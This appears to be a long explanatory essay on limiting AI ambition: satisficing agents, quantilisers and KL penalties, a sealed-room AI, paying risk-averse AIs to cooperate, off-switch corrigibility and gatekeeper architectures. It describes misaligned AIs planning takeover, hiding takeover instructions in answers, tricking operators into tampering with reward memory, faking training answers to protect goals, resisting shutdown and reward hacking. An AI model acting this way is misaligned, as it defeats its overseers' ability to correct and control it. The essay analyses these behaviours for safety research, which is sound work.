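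It could also mix walking with staying at home. Neither alone can give exactly 3, so the robot sets the nearest possible target for each, which is 4 for walking and 0 for staying. It then walks with probability ¾, which gives an average of ¾ × 4 = 3.

Working backwards from the last step shows that this always succeeds, provided the world model is correct and the target was achievable at the start. The guarantee covers only the average. This robot brings home none, four or eight oranges, but never three. The algorithm also does not completely rule out extreme behaviour. When the robot walks, it must then buy as few oranges as possible, and in other cases the agent would have to collect as much as possible for the rest of the task. Whether this happens depends on which pair of actions the agent mixes.

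### Learning to hit a target

The robot in the example knows the odds, but most real agents have to learn them. SatisfIA's early experiments adapted *Q-learning*, in which an agent estimates by trial and error how much long-term reward each action will lead to.

In the simplest version, the agent aimed at every step for a fixed fraction λ of the way from the worst available action to the best. This worked as intended in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with different payouts and its choices don't affect what happens next. The average total rose in a straight line with λ. In a boat-racing game, where choices do affect what happens next, the relationship was curved. In one small example the expected total was 20λ², so an agent that aimed halfway at every step got 5 rather than 10. The designers therefore couldn't choose λ to get the total they wanted.

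Passing a target from step to step should have solved this, but learning made it unstable. An ordinary Q-learner only has to identify the best action, whereas an agent with an aspiration needs accurate value estimates because it uses them to rescale its target. Early in training these estimates were too low, which made the target seem hard to reach, so the agent began each episode by maximising. It later learned to compensate for overshooting by avoiding reward at the end of the episode. Its average reward then matched the target, even though it was still maximising part of the time.

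A cruder rule, which subtracts each reward from the target, was more stable, although it can leave the agent with a target it can no longer meet. The experiments showed promise in bandit problems but fell short beyond them, with poor results in a simple grid world where the agent had to find an exit. Heitzig's group then turned to planning with a world model supplied in advance.

### Several targets at once

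*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the planning version to several quantities. For example, the user might ask for ten pieces of fruit, any mixture of apples and oranges, at no more than one euro each. The user describes a set of acceptable combinations, and the AI never combines fruit and money into a single score. The set must be convex, meaning that any average of two acceptable combinations is also acceptable.

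When there are several quantities, it is too hard to work out everything the AI could achieve, so the algorithm finds a few *reference policies* and works inside the shape formed by their average results. For two quantities it needs three policies, which give a triangle. Suppose these are staying at home (0 oranges, €0), buying eight cheap oranges (8, €4) and buying eight expensive ones (8, €8). Four oranges for €3 is inside this triangle, because staying at home half the time and buying each kind a quarter of the time gives that result on average.

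The AI can choose afresh at each step instead of sticking to one of those three policies, any of which could be as extreme as the ice age. At each step, it first chooses an action freely. It then chooses one corrective action for each corner of the triangle, and moves and shrinks the set of acceptable results to fit what each action can achieve. Finally, it calculates a probability for each action that keeps the average result acceptable, making the freely chosen action as likely as possible.

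Dima and colleagues proved that the expected totals end up in the acceptable set whenever the reference triangle overlaps it at the start. The proof assumes that the AI can see the complete state of the world, that its model is correct, and that the world never returns to an earlier state. For d quantities, the time needed for each decision grows in proportion to the number of possible actions, and no faster than about the fourth power of d if the acceptable set has a simple enough shape. They couldn't prove a limit on how long it takes to find the reference policies, but in experiments with small random worlds, the number of attempts seemed to grow in proportion to d.

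For existential safety, the most useful application is to set targets for the probabilities of events instead of for quantities. The user can ask for at least a 90 per cent chance that a cure succeeds and at most a one-in-a-million chance of an accident. Because this limit applies directly to the accident, good outcomes elsewhere can't offset a higher chance of it. But the limit covers only the accidents the user lists, whereas a quantiliser's weaker bound covers all outcomes.

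### Choosing among adequate plans

A robot can bring home three oranges by buying them, stealing them or threatening the greengrocer. All three plans meet the aspiration, so the robot's safety depends on how it chooses among them. Dima and colleagues point out that choosing at random among adequate actions is already a modest precaution, since an action chosen this way is unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

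Dima and colleagues also propose criteria that don't require much knowledge of human values. One is *disordering potential*, which measures how unpredictable the AI could make the future from a given state if it malfunctioned or tried to cause chaos. A robot with the keys to a power station has a high disordering potential even if it never uses them. This criterion captures some of the unused power that Critch's boundary formulas miss. They recommend using such criteria to make some actions less likely, rather than treating them as quantities to minimise, because an AI that minimised disorder whatever the consequences would be another maximiser.

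The best-known measure of an AI's effect on the world is *attainable utility preservation*, which the researcher Alexander Turner developed. It compares what the AI could achieve after an action with what it could achieve after doing nothing, for a set of n extra goals that may have nothing to do with its task:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here R(s, a) is the normal reward for action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ is how well the AI could do at extra goal i from then on, and λ sets the size of the penalty. This λ is unrelated to the one in the Q-learning experiments.

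Suppose the extra goals are keeping a vase intact and filling the garage with boxes. If the robot does nothing, it could score 1 on the vase and 0.5 on the garage. Rushing to the market earns a reward of 1 but knocks over the vase, so the robot can score only 0 on that goal. With λ = 1, the penalty is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Taking its owner's credit card also earns 1, but the robot could then fill the whole garage, so the penalty is (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25. Walking carefully earns 0.9, because it takes longer, but has no penalty, so the robot chooses it.

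The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, so it discourages the robot from taking the card. The extra goals don't have to describe what people want. Turner and his collaborators found that even randomly generated goals could reduce side effects in small simulated worlds.

But the formula measures only what the AI itself could do. A robot might avoid the penalty by building a second robot that breaks vases, as long as the first robot's own abilities stayed the same. The comparison with doing nothing is also awkward for an AI meant to end the acute risk period. Preventing a catastrophe changes what almost everyone can do afterwards, including the AI, so a penalty strong enough to stop an AI from taking over the world may also stop it from preventing the catastrophe.

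### Keeping a language model close to its reference

Developers already use a penalty for unusual behaviour when they train language models. They start with a *reference model*, train a separate *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the language model to earn a high reward without straying too far from the reference. If π(y) is the probability that the new model gives answer y, and π₀(y) is the probability that the reference gives it, training looks for the π that maximises

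E[U] − β D(π‖π₀), where D(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

U is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and D is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. D is the logarithm of how many times more likely an answer has become, averaged over the answers the new model gives.

A KL penalty resembles a quantiliser, but a quantiliser limits how much more likely each action can become, while the KL penalty limits only an average over actions. Suppose a bug in the reward model gives a reward of over a million to an answer that the reference model produces once in 10¹⁸ answers. Training could raise this to once in 100,000. The average reward would rise by at least 10, but the KL divergence would be only about 0.0003 because the model would still rarely give that answer. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 would give it at most once in 10¹⁶ answers.

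Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if a reward is *heavy-tailed*, meaning its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, some policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward model, that policy's answers may be no better than the reference model's. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of real quality, the answers keep improving as the KL penalty is weakened.

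"Catastrophic" here means that the optimisation achieves nothing, not that it causes an existential catastrophe. The result also applies beyond KL penalties. Kwa and colleagues studied an agent that chooses at random among answers above a reward threshold, much as a satisficer or a quantiliser might. With heavy-tailed errors, raising the threshold eventually returns the average quality to its level before any optimisation. A quantiliser's bound can therefore limit the harm from a bad score without making the score useful.

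Kwa and colleagues sampled thousands of answers and found that two open reward models looked light-tailed, or close to it. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high rewards. The best one was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would have added 13 units of KL divergence, for a negligible gain in average reward. But they couldn't search every string, and a later attack found nonsense text to which reward models gave abnormally high scores. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) cite that attack in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* as a case where heavy tails come from the reward model's own weaknesses.

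Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when the tails are heavy. They trained a small language model on rewards from an even smaller reward model, having raised the rewards to powers as high as the tenth to exaggerate the extremes. A stronger reward model, which played no part in training, stood in for human judgement. With a KL penalty, the training reward generally kept rising while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. They then replaced the KL divergence with the *Rényi divergence*,

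D_α(π‖π₀) = (1/(α − 1)) log Σ π(y)(π(y)/π₀(y))^(α−1),

which gives more weight to large increases in probability as α grows. For the strange answer above, the KL divergence was 0.0003, but the Rényi divergence with α = 2 is about 18. With α between 2 and 10, the stronger model's score typically rose and then levelled off. As α goes to infinity, the divergence becomes the logarithm of the largest increase in any answer's probability, and capping that at log(1/q) gives exactly the quantiliser's limit. So the experiment is some evidence that Taylor's kind of limit works better than an average, though only for a small model with artificially exaggerated rewards.

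A simpler method is *best-of-n*, in which a model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. No answer can become more than n times as likely, so best-of-100 has the same bound on harm as a quantiliser with q = 0.01. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that best-of-n can still select bad answers if the reward model is accurate only for typical ones, and proposes lowering the reward of answers that look unfamiliar.

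All these methods inherit the faults of the reference model. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that staying close to the reference limits how much *reward hacking* (earning reward by exploiting flaws in the reward) can increase. The total stays small only if the reference rarely hacks the reward. The reference also has to be competent. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that when the reference is poor, a strong penalty for departing from it keeps the new model near the reference's performance, while a weak penalty lets the new model exploit the reward again.

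Developers can improve the model further by periodically replacing the reference with the latest model. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026), k rounds of this should in theory lead to the same policy as one round with a penalty of β/k, so ten rounds would have the effect of a penalty ten times weaker. In the paper's experiments, the resets reached a significantly higher true reward than a single round did. But each reset also makes the original reference, which people had reason to trust, less relevant.

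*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that a KL limit stops being reliable for an advanced agent when the reference is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted person would do. Such a predictor is uncertain about the person, so it gives some probability to actions the person would never take, which a reward-seeking agent can exploit. Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model and found evidence that the problem is plausibly relevant in practice, although models in 2024 were too weak to show the full failure. They propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do", so that the AI avoids any action the person might not have taken. This rule is safer in unfamiliar situations, but the acute risk period is likely to be full of them, so an AI that follows the rule may often do nothing.

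## Would limited ambition keep a misaligned AI from seizing power?

An AI that stays close to a trusted reference is only as safe as the reference. If this approach fails, developers could end up with a *misaligned* AI, one that pursues goals they didn't intend. For example, it might want to make as many paperclips as possible, and it would be dangerous mainly because controlling the world would let it make far more of them. If it cared only about paperclips made in the next few hours, was content with a few boxes of them, or always put obeying people first, it would have much less reason to seize power. Any of these limits could work even though the AI's goal is wrong.

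### An AI that cares only about today

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes an AI that shares a sealed room with a human operator. The AI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the room's only door ends the *episode*, and the AI gets zero reward for each remaining step. The AI maximises only the current episode's reward.

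If the operator asks for a cancer treatment, the AI could hide instructions in its answer for building a machine that takes over the world. But the instructions can have no effect until the operator carries the answer outside, and by then the AI has already received all the reward it is trying to maximise, so even a clever plan would gain it nothing. The AI therefore has no reason to look for a way out, whereas an ordinary locked box is safe only as long as the AI inside can't find one.

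This argument has a gap, because the AI has to learn how the world works and may get it wrong. The operator types in a reward and the computer stores it. The AI could believe that its reward is the number typed or the number stored, and both beliefs fit the evidence equally well as long as nobody has tampered with the computer's memory. If the AI came to believe that its reward is the stored number, it might trick the operator into getting someone to alter the memory later.

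Cohen and colleagues therefore make the AI favour world models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model that gives the AI a reason to meddle outside the room needs more memory than the true model, because it has to track the outside world too. Under this assumption, they prove that the probability that the AI eventually settles on harmless models approaches 1 as the penalty on memory increases.

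The guarantee is weak because the theorem doesn't say when "eventually" is, and the AI could be ambitious in the meantime. The proof also requires the AI's initial hypotheses to include the truth about its environment, which means simulating the entire world alongside many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues say that nobody could run the algorithm. Their evidence for the assumption about memory is that successful programs on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments, which falls well short of showing that the assumption holds for a model of the world.

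The room doesn't protect the operator, either. Because the AI earns nothing once the door opens, it has a reason to keep her inside until the time limit. It also earns its reward by convincing her, whether or not it is right. Cohen and colleagues think people can deal with wrong but convincing answers by trial and error. After one answer proves faulty, a better-informed team can go in and ask for the strongest argument against the next. This is reasonable for a cancer treatment but much less so for a system meant to protect the world, because the first faulty answer could cause a catastrophe.

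Dalrymple applies time limits to tasks in the outside world. He argues that this avoids *lock-in*, an arrangement of values or power that can no longer be changed, because people can choose something different when the time is up. But the effects of a task can outlast it. An AI given one week to maximise a harvest would gain nothing from holding power next year, but it might ruin the soil within the week. An AI given 30 years could gain by seizing power in the first year and using it for the other 29. Short tasks are therefore much safer than long ones, but even a short task needs a rule about what condition the AI must leave the world in.

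### An AI that is content with $500

In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Elliott Thornley develop in detail MacAskill's earlier suggestion of making AIs risk-averse. They propose training AIs to be *risk-averse in resources*, so that they value each additional unit of money, compute or material less than the one before, and then paying them to cooperate.

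The recommended utility function is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future income, and α sets how risk-averse it is. Economists call this *constant absolute risk aversion*, or CARA. With α = 0.01, a sure $500 is worth 1 − e^(−5) = 0.993. The whole universe is worth at most 1. If a failed rebellion leaves the AI with nothing, then a rebellion with a chance p of success is worth at most p, so the AI rebels only if p is above 99.3 per cent. Paying it $1,000 raises this to 99.995 per cent. A *risk-neutral* AI, which values every dollar equally, would want more than half the universe to give up a 50 per cent chance of taking all of it.

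The AI may not trust people to pay. If it thinks they will pay x dollars with probability q, it cooperates when q × u(x) is greater than p, which means

x > −100 ln(1 − p/q).

| Chance that a takeover succeeds (p) | Chance that people pay (q) | Smallest payment that prevents rebellion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 90 per cent | $12 |
| 50 per cent | 90 per cent | $82 |
| 50 per cent | 51 per cent | $394 |
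| 90 per cent | 95 per cent | $295 |
| 99 per cent | 95 per cent | No payment is enough |

Both probabilities are the AI's own estimates. The proposal depends on the AI thinking it is more likely to be paid for cooperating than to succeed in rebelling. If it does, the payments needed are small. If the AI discounts future income at 10 per cent a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. Forethought recommends paying much more, partly as a margin for error and partly because AIs may be owed something for their work. Each running copy should get its own wage, in case the copies don't care about one another.

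Developers don't need to hit α = 0.01 exactly. An AI with α 10,000 times smaller would need $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which may still be a bargain for the labour of a superintelligence. Too much risk aversion would be a nuisance, though not an existential catastrophe, because the AI would start to prefer small, safe thefts to larger payments it might not receive. Even with α = 0.01, it would rather steal $300 with 99 per cent certainty (worth 0.94) than accept a 51 per cent chance of $394 (worth 0.50).

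Payment could also persuade a misaligned AI to do useful work. Suppose proving a safety result would cut its chance of a successful takeover from 50 to 49 per cent. A risk-neutral AI would want almost 2 per cent of the universe in return, while the risk-averse AI would want $1.99. The risk-averse AI could still take risks with other people's money. Most hedge fund traders are risk-averse about their own wealth, so their employers design bonuses that lead them to take more risk with the fund's money.

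### How the bargain could fail

An AI that is almost certain to win will rebel whatever people offer. Forethought accepts this, but expects less powerful AIs to come first, perhaps as earlier stages in the training of the same system. Those AIs would have reason to fear that an apparent opportunity to rebel was a test. People could pay them to admit they were misaligned and to help align their successors. The proposal therefore provides temporary rather than permanent safety, and works only if people use the time well.

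The AI also has to believe the offer. Developers control nearly everything it sees, and they often make fake offers in tests. Thornley and MacAskill propose making real payments, in training as well as afterwards, and leaving evidence that would be hard to fake, such as public records of a charitable trust set up to pay AIs. Small sums help because a promise of 10 cents a day is much easier to believe than a promise of half the universe. They also make it hard for outsiders to bribe the AI. If the AI trusts a developer 51 per cent and a stranger 50 per cent, it will prefer the developer's offer of $394 to the stranger's offer of the whole universe.

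Under CARA, an AI that already earns money it would keep after a failed rebellion is no more willing to rebel, because existing wealth shrinks the value of a payment and the value of a takeover in the same proportion. An AI with $500 that nobody can take away still needs a 99.3 per cent chance of success before it will turn down another sure $500. Apart from risk neutrality, no other attitude to risk has this property. But the existing $500 also leaves less than 0.007 units of utility at stake in the decision, so even a slight motive of another kind, such as a dislike of being monitored, could outweigh the money.

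Risk aversion might also deprive people of a warning. A risk-neutral AI may attempt a takeover while its chances are still poor, and a failed attempt would alarm people. A risk-averse AI with equally bad goals would wait. But an attempt that gets far enough to convince people probably has a real chance of succeeding, and they could still dismiss it as a malfunction. Developers could instead pay an AI to reveal its goals. For example, a developer could give the AI $1,000, promise not to punish it, and instruct it to donate the money to a particular charity. If the AI spends the money on something else, it has shown that it has other goals. This is a much safer way to get evidence, but it would alarm far fewer people than a failed takeover. A company might also retrain its models until they stopped revealing such goals.

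The hardest objection is that caution could make even an AI with good motives dangerous. Suppose an AI cares only about human welfare, and is as cautious about welfare as it is about money. It might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly help everyone, because the instruction slightly raises the chance of a hellish future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out something worse. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining CARA with the unconstrained pursuit of welfare, and prefer to combine it with following instructions within rules.

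They also think payment would reduce the problem, because a risk-averse AI values softening a catastrophe almost as much as preventing one. If it is 90 per cent sure that it could still receive and spend its wages in a catastrophe, it will tolerate instructions that make one about ten times as likely. But if the risk starts out tiny, an instruction might multiply it by 1,000, and the AI would then have to be 99.9 per cent sure. This matters for an AI meant to end the acute risk period, because much of that job would be choosing between risks.

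### An AI that puts obedience first

An AI could have large ambitions and still be safe if it always ranked obedience above them. The standard model of whether an AI would let a person switch it off is the *off-switch game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait for its owner to either allow it or switch the robot off.

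Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to clear out its owner's attic. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that this is worth 10 to her and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 4, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the owner always decides correctly, waiting for her decision has an expected value of 7, because she stops the robot whenever clearing the attic would be a mistake. A robot that aims to satisfy her preferences but is uncertain what they are therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch.

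The robot can easily lose that reason to wait. If the owner decides wrongly 40 per cent of the time, waiting is worth only 3 and the robot does better to ignore her. It gains nothing by waiting if it is certain that she wants the attic cleared, or if it is misaligned and so has no use for her judgement.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, instead rewards the AI for waiting, whatever it believes. (*Corrigible* means willing to accept correction or shutdown.) His AI has five objectives, in descending order of weight:

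1. Wait for a human decision.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Say only true things.
4. Avoid irreversible effects, which it measures with a version of attainable utility preservation.
5. Do the task.

The AI in Nayebi's proposal maximises the weighted sum α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅. The task score U₅ must lie between −B and B, and the weights must be far enough apart that gains on lower-priority objectives can't outweigh a loss on a higher-priority one. If B is 1 and any irreversible action scores −0.5 or worse on U₄, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. Acting without permission changes U₁ from +1 to −1, which lowers the sum by 20. In return, truthfulness, reversibility and the task together could raise it by at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19.

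Nayebi's first theorem covers a single round of the game. It assumes that the objectives are exactly right, that waiting is always possible, and that the AI optimises perfectly. Under those conditions, the AI always waits, leaves the switch working, tells no lies and avoids irreversible effects. Within those limits, it does the task as well as it can. The theorem doesn't require the human to be rational, which is an advance on the original game.

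A second theorem allows for errors in what the AI has learned. With the weights above, the chance of a failure in one round is at most 3.2ε, where ε is the AI's shortfall in planning plus four times the largest error in its learned utility. An ε of 0.01 allows a 3.2 per cent chance of failure. Lowering that limit to one in a million would require an ε of about 0.0000003. Because the bound uses the largest error in any situation, it becomes useless if the AI badly misjudges even one unfamiliar situation. Nayebi extends the guarantee to many steps and to AIs that build other AIs, again with a limit on the learning error.

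Nayebi proves that an obedient AI can do harm on average and that a disobedient one can do good. To show that his AI does no harm on average, he must assume that the overseer switches it off whenever that would be better given what she knows, and that switching it off isn't itself harmful on average. But a person supervising a superintelligence may know little beyond what it tells her, and although Nayebi's AI must say only true things, it can choose which ones to mention.

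He also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an AI that someone has hacked will ever disobey. But an efficient check is possible over a fixed number of steps, which is another reason to prefer tasks that end.

### Rankings that no reward can overturn

Nayebi's AI still adds everything up into one number, so its obedience depends on the ceiling on the task score, B. If B were 10 instead of 1, the same weights would allow the AI to disobey for a good enough result. A strictly ordered AI would consider the task only when its options were exactly equal on everything ranked above the task, so no reward could lead it to disobey.

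Strict ordering violates continuity, one of the four axioms behind expected utility maximisation. It is also awkward in practice, because real options are almost never exactly equal. If one plan leaves the off switch working with a probability of 99.9999 per cent and another with 99.9998 per cent, a strictly ordered AI must take the first, even if the second would cure cancer. It would spend its time on tiny increases in the probability that the switch works.

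Leaving some of an AI's preferences incomplete, so that it doesn't rank certain outcomes against each other, is another way to keep it from disobeying for a reward. Thornley has proposed training AIs to have no preference between being shut down sooner and being shut down later. Such an AI could still prefer more paperclips to fewer when shutdown comes at the same time, but extra paperclips would not make it prefer a later shutdown to an earlier one. If it also follows a rule against giving up anything it values to change the odds of shutdown, it won't spend resources on resisting shutdown.

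Incomplete preferences could be combined with ordered objectives. The AI would rank safety above the task when it could compare two options, and would have no preference between them when it couldn't. Coherence arguments don't rule this out. These gaps in its preferences remove one motive for resisting shutdown, but they don't make the AI obey any other instruction, and it might still disable the off switch by accident while doing something else.

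### Do trained limits hold when the stakes rise?

Developers can't safely train an AI on real chances to take over the world, so they have to train it on small choices and hope that what it learns carries over to enormous ones. For risk aversion, the small choices are at least easy to grade, because the target utility function determines the right answer to every bet. Forethought suggests offering an AI real bets, such as $4 for sure against a 50% chance of $10, rewarding the choice that matches the utility function, and letting the AI spend its winnings.

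But AIs with very different utility functions can make the same choices when the stakes are small. Suppose the intended utility function is 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is wealth in dollars, but training produces one with an extra term, 10^(−12)w. At $1,000, the extra term adds a billionth of a unit, which no test would detect. At $10¹⁵, roughly all the wealth in the world, it adds 1,000 units. This AI would give up a sure $500 for a 1 per cent chance of $10¹⁵.

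Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested how well risk aversion learned on small bets carries over to much larger ones. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on bets with prizes of up to $100, then offered it bets with astronomically large prizes. In each large bet, one option stood for cooperating with people and another for rebelling. The model chose to cooperate about 2 per cent of the time before training and around 70 per cent after training on worked answers. Training on pairs of better and worse answers raised the rate to 52 per cent, and adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran raised it to 39 per cent.

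That is surprisingly good for a jump of 98 orders of magnitude, and other models showed similar effects. But as Zhang and colleagues say, a safeguard that fails in nearly a third of cases isn't reliable.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to teach the same disposition as part of a model's character. They wrote twelve versions of a "constitution", a list of first-person statements such as "I am content with enough". One copy of the model, the teacher, had the constitution in its instructions. A second copy, the student, answered 960 open-ended questions about decisions under uncertainty without seeing the constitution, and was trained to answer more as the teacher would. None of the questions used the test's format of numbered odds and prizes.

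The table shows how often each model chose the cooperative option, averaged across medium, high and astronomical stakes, under the constitution that worked best for that model.

| Model | Before training | After training | Constitution in the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44 per cent | 54 per cent | 85 per cent |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19 per cent | 39 per cent | 86 per cent |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10 per cent | 86 per cent | 87 per cent |
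| Gemma-4-31B | 14 per cent | 91 per cent | 88 per cent |

All four models could play a risk-averse character when told to, but only the two Gemma models reliably became risk-averse themselves. These results are also inflated because they come from the best of twelve constitutions, chosen after the test. Constitutions that described the model's character worked better than those that gave it instructions for particular situations.

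The best Gemma-4-31B student learned something cruder than the target. Whenever it had to divide a budget between a gamble and a safe option, it put nothing into the gamble, and it turned down all 64 favourable bets that were close to the threshold. It typically answered the budget questions in two tokens, without calculating anything. An AI that refuses every gamble won't risk a takeover, but it also won't take a chance on a promise of payment. Some training on worked answers did better. One version, which included questions with tied options, brought the same model to 89 per cent cooperation while it still accepted nearly all the good bets.

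Training also made all four models more inclined to prefer smaller rewards now to larger ones later, which Dhoot and colleagues hadn't aimed for. On Qwen3.8-27B, the rate of preferring the smaller, earlier reward rose from 33 per cent to between 68 and 78 per cent, depending on the constitution. Impatience might make an AI less interested in a long campaign for power, as in Cohen's sealed room. But it also makes an AI less attracted to deferred payment, which Thornley and MacAskill rely on for work that people can't yet evaluate, such as alignment research.

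Ordinary training may push models either way. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models in *AI as Decision-Maker* and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk-averse. But in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) report that newer models have become more risk-neutral overall. Offered an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, GPT-4.1 valued the bet at 7.57 tokens and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which counts as fully risk-neutral on their measure. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose, so the trend isn't inevitable. Still, developers who want risk-averse AI will probably have to train for it deliberately. Mikaelson and colleagues also warn that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict what it does when it has a real opportunity to break a rule.

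Studies of other dispositions give mixed evidence on whether training would carry over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour then fell to about zero in a test that put them in fictional dilemmas, a very different role from advising. Training on cases like those in the test also improved test scores, but not the results of separate audits. This fits the finding that describing a character works better than drilling particular responses.

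In December 2026, however, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A real opportunity to seize power would be unlike anything in training. A capable AI might also recognise the small bets as training and fake the right answers to protect its real goals. Thornley and MacAskill hope to instil risk aversion before an AI can do this, since it is a simple disposition that models seem to learn quickly. In one earlier experiment, 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles. It is still unknown whether caution learned that quickly would survive the rest of training, in which developers reward the AI for getting things done.

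## Which system designs would hold a powerful AI to a safety specification?

Training may give an AI motives that nobody intended, and its choices between small bets can't establish what it would do with a real chance at power. Whatever the AI's motives, a component called a *gatekeeper* can check its proposed plans and allow only those that meet a safety specification. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, 2024) mentions balancing electricity grids and optimising clinical trials as jobs an AI might do with a gatekeeper checking its plans.

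A gatekeeper helps only if people can trust it. Dalrymple would rely on mathematical proof, so that the part people have to trust is very small. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would rely on a powerful AI that predicts harm but has no goals.

### The Open Agency Architecture

The *Open Agency Architecture*, Dalrymple's 2022 plan for ending the acute risk period, separates three activities: learning about the world and about what people want, planning, and acting. Dalrymple had the whole planet in mind, but as a smaller example, suppose several countries share an electricity grid and want an AI to run it through the winter.

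They start by building a world model that people can read. AI systems called modellers turn scientific knowledge and data into a formal description of the power stations, cables, weather and demand. Engineers review each change much as programmers review code, and software records who has approved what and where experts disagree. Other AI systems search for events that the model allows but would astonish an expert, such as a city using no electricity at dinner time, since these may reveal a mistake. The model covers several scales but doesn't use them all at once. In Kolly and Segerie's example of a robot in a room, the model has to include the chemistry if the robot is doing a chemistry experiment, but otherwise it can usually ignore the molecules.

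Next, AI systems called elicitors help hospitals, factories and households write their wishes in the formal language of the world model. Most wishes are limits, such as "no hospital loses power for more than a minute", and a few describe the job itself. If engineers later add home batteries to the model, people may have to rewrite wishes that didn't account for them.

An AI then searches for a policy by practising inside the world model. Dalrymple cites MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a separate model of the game. A simulator tests the AI on the worst events the world model allows, so a policy that works only in mild conditions will score badly. The search produces many policies that favour different groups to different degrees. A checker tries to prove limits on how badly each policy could perform against the specification.

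The groups still have to agree on one policy. Suppose there are only two groups, the hospitals and the factories, and each scores every policy from 0 to 10. Each gives its own favourite 10 and the other group's favourite 0, so tossing a coin between the favourites would give each group an average of 5. Turan, Collins and colleagues, in a 2023 roadmap for a small prototype, suggest *Nash bargaining*, which picks the option with the largest product of the groups' gains over such a lottery. A compromise worth 7 to each group has a product of 2 × 2 = 4, so it beats one worth 8.5 to the hospitals and 5.5 to the factories, which has a product of 3.5 × 0.5 = 1.75. The groups then read a report that compares the chosen compromise with carrying on as before, and vote on whether to use it, though deciding who gets a vote is harder than calculating the compromise.

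Finally, the policy runs for a limited time. It works at a high level and delegates the details to narrow agents with much shorter deadlines. In Kolly and Segerie's account, the top-level policy might run for a week and a narrow agent for a minute. An agent's reward turns negative if it is still running after its deadline, so it does better to stop by then. This penalty works as a shutdown timer rather than a shutdown button, because it gives the agent no reason to let people stop it early.

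### Four hypotheses

Dalrymple's plan rests on four hypotheses:

- **Scientific sufficiency:** it is feasible to build a world model that is accurate enough to end the acute risk period and that a group of people fully understands.
- **Deontic sufficiency:** a short, understandable and achievable set of constraints would be enough for existential safety.
- **Model-checking feasibility:** a checker could prove useful limits on what a highly capable policy will do, soon enough for developers to adopt the method.
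- **Time-bounded optimisation:** developers can train capable AI systems to work to a deadline in a way that avoids lock-in.

Dalrymple thought all four were plausible but was "pretty confident" only about time limits. Kolly and Segerie report that the best methods could verify neural networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and about a million in 2022, but could still verify agents trained by reinforcement learning only in simple environments.

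He also argued that if any hypothesis failed, people would notice before deployment, so the result would be a failed project rather than a catastrophe. This is convincing for model checking, because a checker that can't find proofs won't approve any policy. It is much less convincing for scientific and deontic sufficiency. If the world model omits a danger, or the specification omits a rule, the checker can produce a valid proof for a policy that kills people, and the failure would not be apparent until the policy ran.

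### Drexler's division of roles

The architecture takes its name and many of its ideas from Eric Drexler's *open agency model*. In an open agency, some AI systems propose plans, others criticise them, others carry out small tasks with budgets and deadlines, and others monitor the results. People guide the choice of plan. Drexler contrasts this with the usual picture of a single powerful agent that plans in private and carries out its plans itself. He thinks an open agency suits large projects, such as building a factory or developing a drug, which already involve many people with different jobs.

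The work is divided by role, so every role could go to an extremely capable model. This division helps because no single system has a goal, a secret plan and the means to carry it out. The systems that propose plans receive their goal as a prompt, which people can change. They also have to write their plans down for other systems to use, and critics can reject a plan that is badly explained.

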